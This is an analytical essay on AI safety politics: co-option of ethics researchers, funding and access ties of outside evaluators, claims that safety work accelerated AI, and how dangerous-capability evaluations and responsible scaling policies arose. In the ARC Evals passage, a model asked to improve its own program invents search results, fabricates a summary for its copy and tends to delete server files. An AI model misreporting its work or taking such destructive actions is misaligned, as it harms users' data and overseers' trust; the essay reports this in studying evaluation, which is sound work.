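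After employees and the public objected to its work for the Pentagon, Google announced an external council on AI ethics. It cancelled the council in April 2019, following a backlash against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Her opponents accused her of hostility to transgender people. If Google hoped the council would make it look responsible, the plan backfired. Critics called the council a fig leaf and a rubber stamp, but it closed too soon to show whether it would have changed a product.

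Google's treatment of its own researchers fits the theory of co-option better. In December 2020 the company dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google said it had accepted her resignation. Employees called it "a retaliatory fire" that followed "unprecedented research censorship", according to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, for what it called breaches of its security policies.

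Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, explain such cases by treating ethics as a commodity. University researchers produce ethical criticism, and technology companies buy it with grants, jobs and sponsorship. The companies want the researchers' reputation for independence, so they have reason to tolerate some criticism. But when criticism threatens a company's business model, the jobs and status disappear, as they did for Gebru. In a related journal article, Phan and colleagues call ethics a form of capital, because a company can build up a good reputation and later use it to protect its profits. This implies that companies will pay most readily for ethics research that changes little.

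The theory explains why a company might hire a critic and then dismiss her. But it risks fitting whatever a company does, since tolerating critics can be explained as a way to gain credibility and dismissing them as a way to protect profits. Evidence against the theory would be a company that gave up something profitable on an ethicist's advice and kept the ethicist. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that industry money has paid for a great deal of good independent research. They also disclose that their book grew out of a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from an academy of social scientists, and that they noticed when seeking support that AI ethics was easy to get funded.

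### Does testing models help the companies?

The co-option debate in the safety stream is mostly about third-party evaluation, in which bodies other than the developers test AI models. The best-known testers are the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. The most forceful attack on them is *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* (2026), by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The adviser considers evaluation harmful for three reasons.

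The first argument is that a test makes people safer only if a bad result leads someone to stop or change something. Apollo assumes in its own plan that regulations will require independent audits, and action when the results are worrying. The adviser replies that no such regulations exist, and knows of no case where a company had to block, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. Evaluation also takes money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such rules.

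The adviser also thinks evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because testing individual models assumes that companies may carry on until somebody proves a particular model is dangerous. Since leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, companies should, in the adviser's view, have to show that their research is safe before continuing. The AI Security Institute says its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe".

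The last complaint is that evaluators aren't independent, because they need the companies' permission to test and often share friends and career prospects with company staff. When they work with a company and say nothing about the risk of extinction, outsiders may conclude that nothing is urgently wrong.

Several readers who commented on the essay thought it overstated its case. One listed existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Not all of them require outside testing, but the code of practice that accompanies the EU act addresses it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the code's second draft already included external evaluation as a measure. The claim that no such regulation exists was therefore too strong, though critics can still question whether the rules would stop a dangerous model.

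The more important reply is that legislators find it hard to require tests nobody knows how to run. They could set up a powerful agency and let it invent the tests later, but this takes more political will, and the agency might become slow and ineffective. If capable testers already exist, a law only has to make companies work with them. One reader drew a comparison with drug regulation in the United States, where the government built up its powers over decades before the 1962 reforms strengthened the requirement that manufacturers provide evidence for their drugs.

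The two sides disagree over whether testing or regulation should come first, but Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) shows how much they agree on. Apollo wrote that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's backing to improve safety, and it listed "safety washing" and false confidence among the risks of its own work. But it also expected tests to help bring about regulation. For instance, if a test showed that a model could hack better than any human, politicians might decide to require safety measures or slow development.

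The science of testing does seem to need the work. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), written at MIRI, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart examine what a regulator must assume to rely on an evaluation. (This Barnett is not the co-founder of Mechanize.) Two of the assumptions are that the testers have thought of all the important threats and that they have drawn out everything the model can do. If a model fails to help with a cyberattack, for example, the tester has to know that a better prompt wouldn't have succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions well, and that the law should make developers state and defend them. Such a law would also answer part of the complaint about the burden of proof.

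Poor tests could still do the harm the adviser fears. Miranda Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". The need for better tests is a good reason to fund research on testing, but a weaker one to run today's tests on a company's new model and let the company advertise the partnership.

The claim that evaluation crowded out campaigning is harder to judge, because the adviser gives no figures for what campaigners lost. The essay also says that evaluation attracts donors and staff who worry about extinction but don't want to say so publicly. This weakens the claim, because such people might not have supported a public campaign even without evaluation. The field's main donor also funded some organisations that pressed for limits on advanced models, so it was not simply choosing between testing and lobbying.

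A ban on superintelligence would also require measurement, because the law would need some way to tell which systems it covers. It could use a proxy, such as a limit on the computing power a company may use for training. Computing power is easier to measure than a model's abilities, but the limit may miss dangerous systems or catch harmless ones.

### Who pays the testers, and who lets them in

A company that pays a tester, or supplies the model the tester needs, can influence it without making a threat. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in an anonymous newsletter, traces some of these ties, but at least one of its figures is wrong. It puts Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes since 2011 at about $336 million, which is less than Coefficient reports committing to AI work in 2025 alone.

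The nonprofit Redwood Research, which tests safety methods, shows how much a small organisation can depend on a few donors. According to the newsletter, its tax filings list revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood drew on its reserves to cover its 2024 expenses of $2.9 million. Coefficient Giving had given it about $25 million over the years. The filings don't explain the fall in revenue, which could just be due to the timing of large grants.

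A grant from Coefficient Giving is not a payment from a frontier developer, but the funder has personal ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's staff in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that he had influenced grants since then, but also no mechanism to prevent it.

SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices, is a useful test of whether such ties lead to favourable assessments. According to the newsletter, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has also repeatedly lowered the company's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to about 1.7. That pattern is hard to reconcile with simple favouritism, although there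 could still be subtler bias in the choice of criteria.

The money may soon come more directly from the companies' success. The OpenAI Foundation plans to make grants, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The foundation would lose money if an evaluator it paid from its stake in OpenAI produced findings that damaged the company.

METR has tried to avoid this problem by finding donors outside the usual network, but it still needs access to unreleased models, and the companies decide whether, when and on what terms to give it. METR's chief executive told 80,000 Hours that its work up to then hadn't provided "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left its staff without formal permission to raise the alarm. The ControlAI adviser says insiders have reported that they can't criticise companies publicly for fear of losing access.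 Those insiders are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claim, but a tester could be cautious without being threatened by a company.

Limited access also makes the tests worse. Outside testers often see only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Apollo Research argues that a rigorous evaluation should also look inside the model to find out why it behaves as it does. Companies want to keep their models private, and testers want to keep their tests private because a company that sees the questions can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy* explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both.

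Taxpayers, not donors, fund the AI Security Institute, but many of its senior staff came from the companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the adviser wrote, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One reader pointed out that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee, because few other people understand the business. The need for expertise is a reasonable defence, but an AI tester without legal powers has to stay on good terms with the company, whereas a financial regulator can demand a bank's records.

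### "Ethics bashing" and the case for the insiders

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti thinks critics of ethics washing can go too far. She calls the habit of dismissing ethics as mere public relations "ethics bashing". In her view, companies that use ethics as a shield and critics who reject it altogether make a similar mistake, because both reduce moral reasoning to a tool for serving somebody's interests. Phan and colleagues quote her description of ethics as a form of enquiry "that aims at a better world".

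Ochigame's own experience partly supports Bietti. While in a well-funded ethics programme with close ties to the industry, he and his colleagues decided that courts shouldn't use software to help decide whom to jail before trial. They needed moral arguments as well as statistics to explain why a more accurate score wouldn't solve the problem. The programme's leader didn't stop them from giving this advice, though he didn't act on it.

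Defenders of company ethics teams make the stronger claim that insiders and their academic allies changed products. Ochigame mentions some technical results, such as Facebook's Fairness Flow and IBM's AI Fairness 360, both announced in 2018 as tools for finding bias in AI systems. Engineers could use these tools in their work more directly than a list of principles. But a tool changes a product only if a team uses it and acts on the results, and the announcements don't show that any team did so.

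The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork's work at Microsoft is a better example of how research and commercial interests can meet. While there, she was the lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Her managers encouraged the research because Microsoft was building a new advertising system, and a service "free of regulatory problems" would be good for business. Ochigame believes that Dwork was sincere and that the company captured her ideas. He doesn't say whether the advertising system became any fairer. But if her managers were worried about regulation, the prospect of binding rules encouraged the research, rather than the research making rules seem unnecessary.

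## The case that the warnings sped up AI development

Some critics think the AI safety stream changed the industry a great deal, but in the wrong direction. They argue that people who warned that AI could become immensely powerful convinced ambitious founders that it was worth building. The movement then supplied the new companies with money, staff and research.

The claim that the warnings sped up AI development contradicts the argument that outside work is futile. If outside books, research and training don't change what firms build or when, they can't have sped up development, and the institutes can't be blamed for OpenAI. A weaker version of the futility argument is compatible with the claim. If Dafoe is right about competition, outsiders could have a large effect when they offer a company a useful idea or a talented engineer, but hardly any when they ask it to slow down.

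### From DeepMind to Anthropic

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in the political magazine Palladium, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the warnings sped up AI development through a chain of events involving DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By "doomers" he means people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and he concedes that many of them find the word offensive. He doesn't share their fear and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he judges the movement by its own standards and argues that it failed.

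DeepMind came first. Landau-Taylor writes that its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the movement, also invested early. Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, supports much of this. Mallaby interviewed Thiel and reports that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to him, partly because Yudkowsky had never recommended a company before. But Mallaby credits Luke Nosek, not Thiel, with driving the first investment by Founders Fund, their venture capital firm. The claim that DeepMind "relied on" the movement for its early funding is an inference, and supporting it would require evidence that the founders couldn't have raised the money elsewhere. At least one founder, Shane Legg, didn't need the investors to tell him that AGI mattered, since he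 had given talks about its dangers before he helped start the company.

For OpenAI, Landau-Taylor points to a 2015 Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference where Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety. Months later, both were among OpenAI's founders. The order of events doesn't prove that the conference led to OpenAI. Sam Altman's original email to Musk about the project is better evidence. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email shows that belief in AI's power and worry about who would control it helped motivate OpenAI's founding, but not that Altman got the belief from Yudkowsky, as Landau-Taylor claims the founders did.

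He also describes FLI as funded by Open Philanthropy, which is misleading for 2015, because Musk gave the institute about ten times as much that year. The correction hardly weakens his case, since it means one of OpenAI's founders was a leading funder of the people giving the warnings.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the best documented link. In 2017 the funder committed $30 million, four times what it had given to all work on AI risk up to October 2016, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. Its published account of the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to give it influence over OpenAI as well as to support the company's work, so a full assessment would have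 to include whatever the board seat achieved. Helen Toner, who later took over the seat, joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn was an early investor, and Landau-Taylor adds that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, soon put in $500 million. FTX's founder was a leading donor to effective altruism and was later found to be running a huge fraud. The movement's money therefore helped Anthropic grow. But Landau-Taylor exaggerates when he writes that the household of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei "controls" the company. She is one of seven co-founders, and he had only just joined the staff. Landau-Taylor also says Open Philanthropy provided approximately all the funding for effective altruist organisations, even though he names FTX's founder as the movement's second-largest donor.

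Recruitment is the hardest link to measure. Landau-Taylor writes that the movement's leaders openly backed recruitment into the AI companies from 2015, when company leaders came to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences, until 2022, when prominent figures began to criticise the companies in public. He says this supplied a substantial fraction of the companies' top researchers, but gives no number. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to list the people behind the main technical advances, find out how each came to the field, and estimate what they would have done otherwise, because a talented programmer might have joined Google without the movement's influence.

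Landau-Taylor also says the outcome was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked a couple of the movement's leaders, including the head of MIRI at the time, why publicity about AI risk wouldn't inspire people to build AI faster. He recalls that both already knew the objection, thought it plausible and gave no argument that the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is one man's memory of private conversations. He admits that he himself pictured a race against foreign projects, similar to the space race, rather than competition for profit between American companies.

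### Would persuading governments have the same effect?

Landau-Taylor expects campaigners to repeat the mistake with governments. He predicts that if they convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, it will drive AI research for military purposes rather than regulate AI to a halt. The same researchers would then continue the same work in military laboratories. He says Washington has driven military research in this way with every powerful new technology for a hundred years.

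This prediction fits nuclear weapons but not nuclear power. Landau-Taylor himself blames environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power for the coal plants that were built, which means a public campaign did hold back a powerful technology. A government can also build weapons with a technology while restricting its civilian use, so a military AI programme could exist alongside a slower commercial industry.

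The forecast has no date, and it applies only if campaigners persuade the government. More military spending on AI wouldn't confirm it by itself, because armed forces have ordinary reasons to want better software. The best evidence would be records showing why officials started a programme and whether they cited warnings about superintelligence. Even if they did, it would matter how they spent the money. Spending on safety research is so small compared with spending on commercial AI that a government could multiply it many times over and barely change the industry's total spending.

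Landau-Taylor also argues that delay doesn't lead to better decisions, and that campaigners who want more time have never explained why society would use it well. He thinks the American government has been getting less competent for decades. In his view, Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. While this decline lasts, putting off powerful AI by five or ten years would leave it to worse institutions. Competence rises and falls over longer periods, but nobody knows when AI will arrive or when institutions will recover, so he thinks a delay could as easily do harm as good. He would rather people tried to improve governments, universities and companies directly.

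Many people want a delay mainly to give alignment researchers time. Landau-Taylor mentions that campaigners think alignment research is falling behind, but he judges delay almost entirely by the quality of institutions. Scientific results accumulate even under bad governments, and a training method discovered in 2028 will still be available in 2033. His conclusion therefore holds only if alignment research would gain little from the extra years, or if worse government would cancel out the gain. Some people who work on the problem doubt that even a century would be enough, but that is a different argument from his.

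### "Pessimization"

The most detailed version of this case comes from Ngo (2026), who joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its safety team and moved to OpenAI in 2021. His essay *What just happened?*, part of a series on the past decade of alignment research, describes how people trying to make AI safe helped to make it more powerful.

Ngo describes the movement's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems are able to do). He thinks the movement mostly did the reverse. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", which means pushing in the wrong direction, not bringing about the worst possible result. Ngo isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who keep achieving the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't be trusted with great power.

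Ngo blames researchers' habit of judging a project by whether it would make AI slightly safer than if they left it alone. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a person who wants a prestigious job can usually argue that taking it would help. He also blames the movement's strong habit of assuming good faith and its members' fear of criticising powerful people in public. While writing the series, he looked up an old post by a critic of this silence and found that he had voted it down. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

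Ngo calls one form of this reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone thinks an outcome is so certain that their own contribution hardly matters, and so becomes one of the main people bringing it about. His central example is Altman's email to Musk. He sees the same mistake in Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The grant would have been only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. But Ngo cites a TechCrunch report that only about $133 million ever arrived, which would make the grant more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI received. Open Philanthropy may not have known in 2017 that the pledges would fall so far short, so the figure is better evidence that the grant mattered than that the funder reasoned badly at the time.

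At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the push to build larger language models, arguing in part that alignment researchers needed more capable systems to study. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this internally and that Geoffrey Irving supported it. Irving then moved to DeepMind, whose leaders had paid little attention to language models because they expected AGI to come from systems that learned by acting in simulated worlds. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Because such assistants barely existed, the company had to build one before it could align it.

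Ngo sometimes has to infer people's motives, and he has already withdrawn one criticism. He had faulted Amodei for publishing OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more computing power and data. Readers replied that the company had held the paper back for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it.

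Some readers also questioned the word "pessimization". One replied to Ngo that it probably doesn't apply if it means leaving things worse than if the movement had never existed, because the world now has more alignment research at any given level of capability than it would have had. Another suggested comparing the movement's actions with what it could easily have done instead, such as refusing to work on capabilities and having those people work on alignment. That comparison makes the charge much more plausible but also weaker, since a group can fall far short of its best option and still do some good.

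A history based on published papers and successful companies will also tend to miss people who held back, and so will funders who look for visible results. Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, told Ngo that in early 2023 his colleagues saw several ways to make language models more capable, but did not pursue them and continued with theoretical work. Nobody gave them credit for this, and the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

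### Learning from human feedback

One technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best test of whether alignment research sped up AI.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may write more questions, because questions often come in lists. To change this, developers show people two of the model's answers and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, so that it can score new answers. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, without having to write down a rule for what makes an answer good.

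Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike hoped this would be a first step towards "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard to check directly. In the early experiments, AI systems learned simple behaviours in toy environments. Later experiments applied the method to language models, which led to OpenAI's InstructGPT. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model browse the web, and some safety researchers joined it because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". A reader who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI recalls telling colleagues that honesty was obviously a poor reason to do the project.

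ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and brought many billions of dollars into the field. Christiano has since defended his work on human feedback, partly by arguing that it wasn't very important to ChatGPT. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he says the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained the system on examples of good dialogues instead. If he is right, this research, meant for alignment, did little to start the boom.

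Ngo answers with a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Training on human feedback seemed to help more than making the model a hundred times larger. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out that this probably exaggerates the benefit, because the developers had trained the model to please those raters. Ngo agreed that the true benefit might be much smaller. He still thinks Christiano, who had worked on the research, should have discussed the result.

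The comparison may also be a poor test of Christiano's claim. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had already learned from examples, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI mentions only GPT-3. If the larger model was the ordinary GPT-3, the result shows that some training in following instructions helps enormously, which Christiano doesn't deny, but not that human feedback works much better than good examples.

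Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, offers some independent support for the importance of feedback. He expected the method, usually abbreviated to RLHF, to fail when Irving's team used it on a chatbot called Sparrow, but concluded afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo also mentions an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no such training and behaved erratically, but it differed from ChatGPT in other ways. A cleaner test would start with two copies of the same model, train one on good dialogues and the other with feedback for the same cost, and let new users compare them. Even that would measure only the quality of the chatbots, not whether a somewhat worse ChatGPT would have attracted less investment.

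In his other defence, Christiano accepts that human feedback may have sped up AI development. He argues that avoiding it would have created an "overhang", meaning unused potential that people could suddenly exploit, such as a large stock of computer chips that better methods could put to use. People would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Dangerous systems would arrive later, but society would have less time to adjust to each step. A reader defending this argument to Ngo said that the months just before AI becomes dangerous are especially valuable, because researchers have realistic systems to study and politicians have a reason to act.

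Ngo thinks people used the argument to excuse almost anything. Supporters of faster progress in one area assumed that something else, usually the supply of chips, would still limit AI later. But AI's success also drew money into chips and data centres. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Altman told him that faster progress in methods would reduce the danger from a later surplus of chips, then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. The reader who defended the argument agreed that impressive demonstrations could undermine it by attracting more investment in hardware. The final stretch hasn't happened yet, so no one knows whether it will be slower than it would otherwise have been.

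These criticisms depend partly on hindsight. Yudkowsky, a longtime harsh critic of the AI companies, praised an early paper on human feedback for measuring how the method breaks down when developers push it too far. When a reader told Ngo about this praise, he said it moved him somewhat towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet. Irving has acknowledged that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thinks the arguments for doing it are often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

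### What would have happened otherwise

The most common reply to both Landau-Taylor and Ngo is that somebody else would have built the same technology soon afterwards. Google Brain, Facebook's AI researchers and many university groups were working on AI without any help from the safety movement. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 already existed in about 2020, which suggests that a determined company could have caught up quickly. One reader replying to Ngo guesses that the safety movement brought AI forward by two to four years at most, though that is still a long time for anyone trying to solve alignment first.

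Ngo answers that in 2022 the most likely "somebody else" was often another alignment researcher. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all developed similar chatbots, and at each company people who cared about alignment did important parts of the work. If they all carried on because the others would, their excuses depended on one another. Ngo also says that DeepMind's leaders preferred another approach until Irving arrived, which counts against the idea that everyone was about to build large language models. To settle the matter, historians would need rival laboratories' plans and budgets from before ChatGPT, showing which laboratories were close to releasing something similar and whether alignment researchers had influenced them.

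A different reply is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment. A company can see at once whether a model writes better code, while nobody has a reliable test of whether a much more capable future system will be safe. Anyone who drew attention to AGI would also have attracted some people who wanted to build it. If so, the imbalance may reflect how hard alignment is rather than bad choices by its researchers. This reply needs evidence that no available strategy would have produced a better ratio of safety to capability. Ngo favours research that aims at a deep scientific understanding of intelligence, but that research hasn't solved alignment either.

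Progress in safety and progress in capability may also be hard to separate. A contributor to *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, told Ngo that scores on about half the benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capability. This suggests that some work presented as safety research measures little besides capability, though it doesn't show that safety research caused the gains in capability. Sam Marks, who leads research on scalable oversight at Anthropic, thinks some overlap is unavoidable because many of a product's most visible faults are failures of alignment. For example, a chatbot that ignores its user is both less useful and less safe. Marks wants critics to count the benefits of alignment research too. He believes today's models could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't because they refrain. He credits alignment research with part of that restraint,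 while Ngo thinks much of it was luck.

Defenders of Anthropic also argue that a developer worried about safety is better than the company that would otherwise take its place. To support this, they need to show that Anthropic displaced a more careless company rather than adding one more competitor, that it behaves differently when caution means giving up something valuable, and that its presence doesn't make rivals hurry. There is at least one promising case for the second point. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. A reader replying to Ngo thinks Anthropic may have given up the position that ChatGPT now has with the public, but would like someone with less at stake than Amodei to confirm the story. If the story is true, concern about safety changed a commercially important decision, though it may have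 delayed the industry only briefly, because OpenAI released its own chatbot.

It is more doubtful that Anthropic displaced anyone. OpenAI continued after Anthropic's founders left, so two companies were competing at the frontier instead of one. Ngo adds that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now says it wants to make safer. Marks works at Anthropic but advises people who want to improve the world against trying to speed up their preferred AI company. He thinks this is "very unlikely" to be the best thing they could do, and would rather they joined a safety team or an outside tester such as METR.

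## The case that the work shaped norms and policy

People who say the warnings sped up AI assume that a small movement can influence an industry. Defenders of the movement agree, but think much of the influence went in the intended direction. Their case is stronger when it explains how a small field can change what large organisations do than when it lists successes, because a sceptic can say that each success would have happened anyway. A small field can keep working on a neglected question until events make it urgent, and have proposals ready when politicians suddenly want some. It can also invent methods that companies and governments adopt, and train people who later staff new institutions.

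### Keeping a question alive

In 2015 a Vox journalist went to an effective altruism conference, expecting to hear mostly about malaria nets and caged hens. Most of his conversations were about AI, and the main panel included Bostrom, Russell and Musk. He wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a useful movement. In 2026, when he worked for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that he had obviously been wrong, which started a debate on an effective altruist forum online.

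In 2015 he had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions were bad at predicting the future, or had little reason to try. The people he met at the conference were willing to think about powerful AI before OpenAI or the transformer existed. But being right early doesn't necessarily mean they persuaded anyone to act.

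The field's concerns reached a wide audience after ChatGPT came out. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, notes that much of the media attention went to long-term risks and human extinction. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Redefining AI governance* (2023) describes "AI safety" as an emerging term gaining prominence around the world. It lists three international events on the subject in four days, ending with the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1–2 November 2023. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* criticises the summit, saying that advances in capability and testing before release "took up much of the oxygen" at the expense of questions about who controls the technology.

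A sceptic in the forum debate replied that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machines familiar decades ago, and that recent progress might have led the Pope and the United Nations to issue the same warnings without any AI safety movement. He may be right about the general idea, but films didn't give officials a list of abilities to test for or a rule for what a company should do if a model had them.

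### An opening after ChatGPT

In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for why governments suddenly adopt proposals they have long ignored. He described three mostly separate "streams": problems that officials notice, often because of a crisis; proposals, which specialists draft and revise for years whether or not anyone wants them; and politics, including elections and the public mood. When a problem and a favourable political moment coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly. Officials then have little time to design a policy, so people with a finished proposal have an advantage.

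In *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff used this framework to study 63 American government documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, when the policy agenda was still taking shape. The framework also fits the months after ChatGPT's release, especially in Britain.

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, but the political opportunity came later. In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that kept its "pro-innovation" approach and proposed regulating uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The government admitted, though, that systems like ChatGPT might change the balance. The pause letter came out the same month. Russell signed it, as did the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth.

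By November the same government was hosting the Bletchley summit. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity.

On Kingdon's account, defenders have to show that the field had proposals ready when the crisis came and that governments turned to them. They don't have to show that the field created the crisis, which came mostly from OpenAI's release of a product.

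The proposals were less ready than the theory suggests. The reading list in *Standards and regulation* dates two relevant essays by Karnofsky to December 2022 and a talk by Beth Barnes on testing to 20 March 2023, all after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, the field had developed arguments about which abilities would be dangerous, and it had a few people who could turn them into a proposal within months.

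Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, looked back at almost two years of these efforts and judged the window "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". This criticises how much the field achieved, but some of its ideas may still have been adopted.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The clearest example of an influential idea is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would make it a serious threat. In 2023 Barnes led a team called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded. The team became METR that December.

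Barnes (2023), in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, reasoned that a company would probably build a catastrophic system either because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it knew the risk but felt that a rival would build something dangerous anyway. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also give rivals something specific to agree on, such as a promise to take certain precautions once a model crosses a certain threshold.

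Her team first tested whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. They wrote a small program that let a language model run commands on a computer and hand parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. They then prompted text-davinci-003, one of the most capable models available to the public, to improve the program that was running it. The model searched a file for the relevant code and found nothing. It reported matches anyway and wrote an invented summary for the copy that had made the request, and it also tended to delete all the files on its server.

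The model didn't refuse the task, so Barnes concluded that it was safe only because it was incompetent. She acknowledged that such tests were expensive, depended on the tester's judgement and might give people ideas for dangerous products. But she thought a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model could spend a few per cent of that on checking it.

Barnes's political plan fits Kingdon's theory of policymaking. She wanted to write good standards before most politicians got involved, have some friendly companies sign up, and then ask governments to make the standards mandatory. Her team also tested GPT-4, as she describes in *Crash Testing GPT-4*. In July 2023, several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included checking whether their models could replicate themselves. The timing suggests that her team influenced this commitment, but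 a shared worry about self-replication could also explain it.

### How the safety framework reached Anthropic

A safety framework is a company policy that uses such tests and specifies in advance which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first such framework, whose origins are unusually well documented.

Karnofsky, who was at Open Philanthropy in 2023, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR that year to develop and pitch the idea of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic put version 1.0 of its own policy into effect on 19 September 2023. It wrote that it had designed the policy "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and also mentioned government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States (Anthropic, 2023). In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader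 framework.

ARC Evals published its own account a week later, on 26 September, now available as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. It says a good policy should cover five things:

1. Limits: which test results would mean that it is unsafe to continue.
2. Protections: which safeguards the company needs to contain the risks.
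3. Evaluation: how the company will catch early warning signs.
4. Response: whether the company is ready to pause if its safeguards fall behind.
5. Accountability: how outsiders can check that the company keeps its word.

Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on US rules for handling dangerous germs. A chess program would be at level 1, and Anthropic's Claude 2 was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and replicating without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing it, the company had to have experts attack its safeguards and find no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

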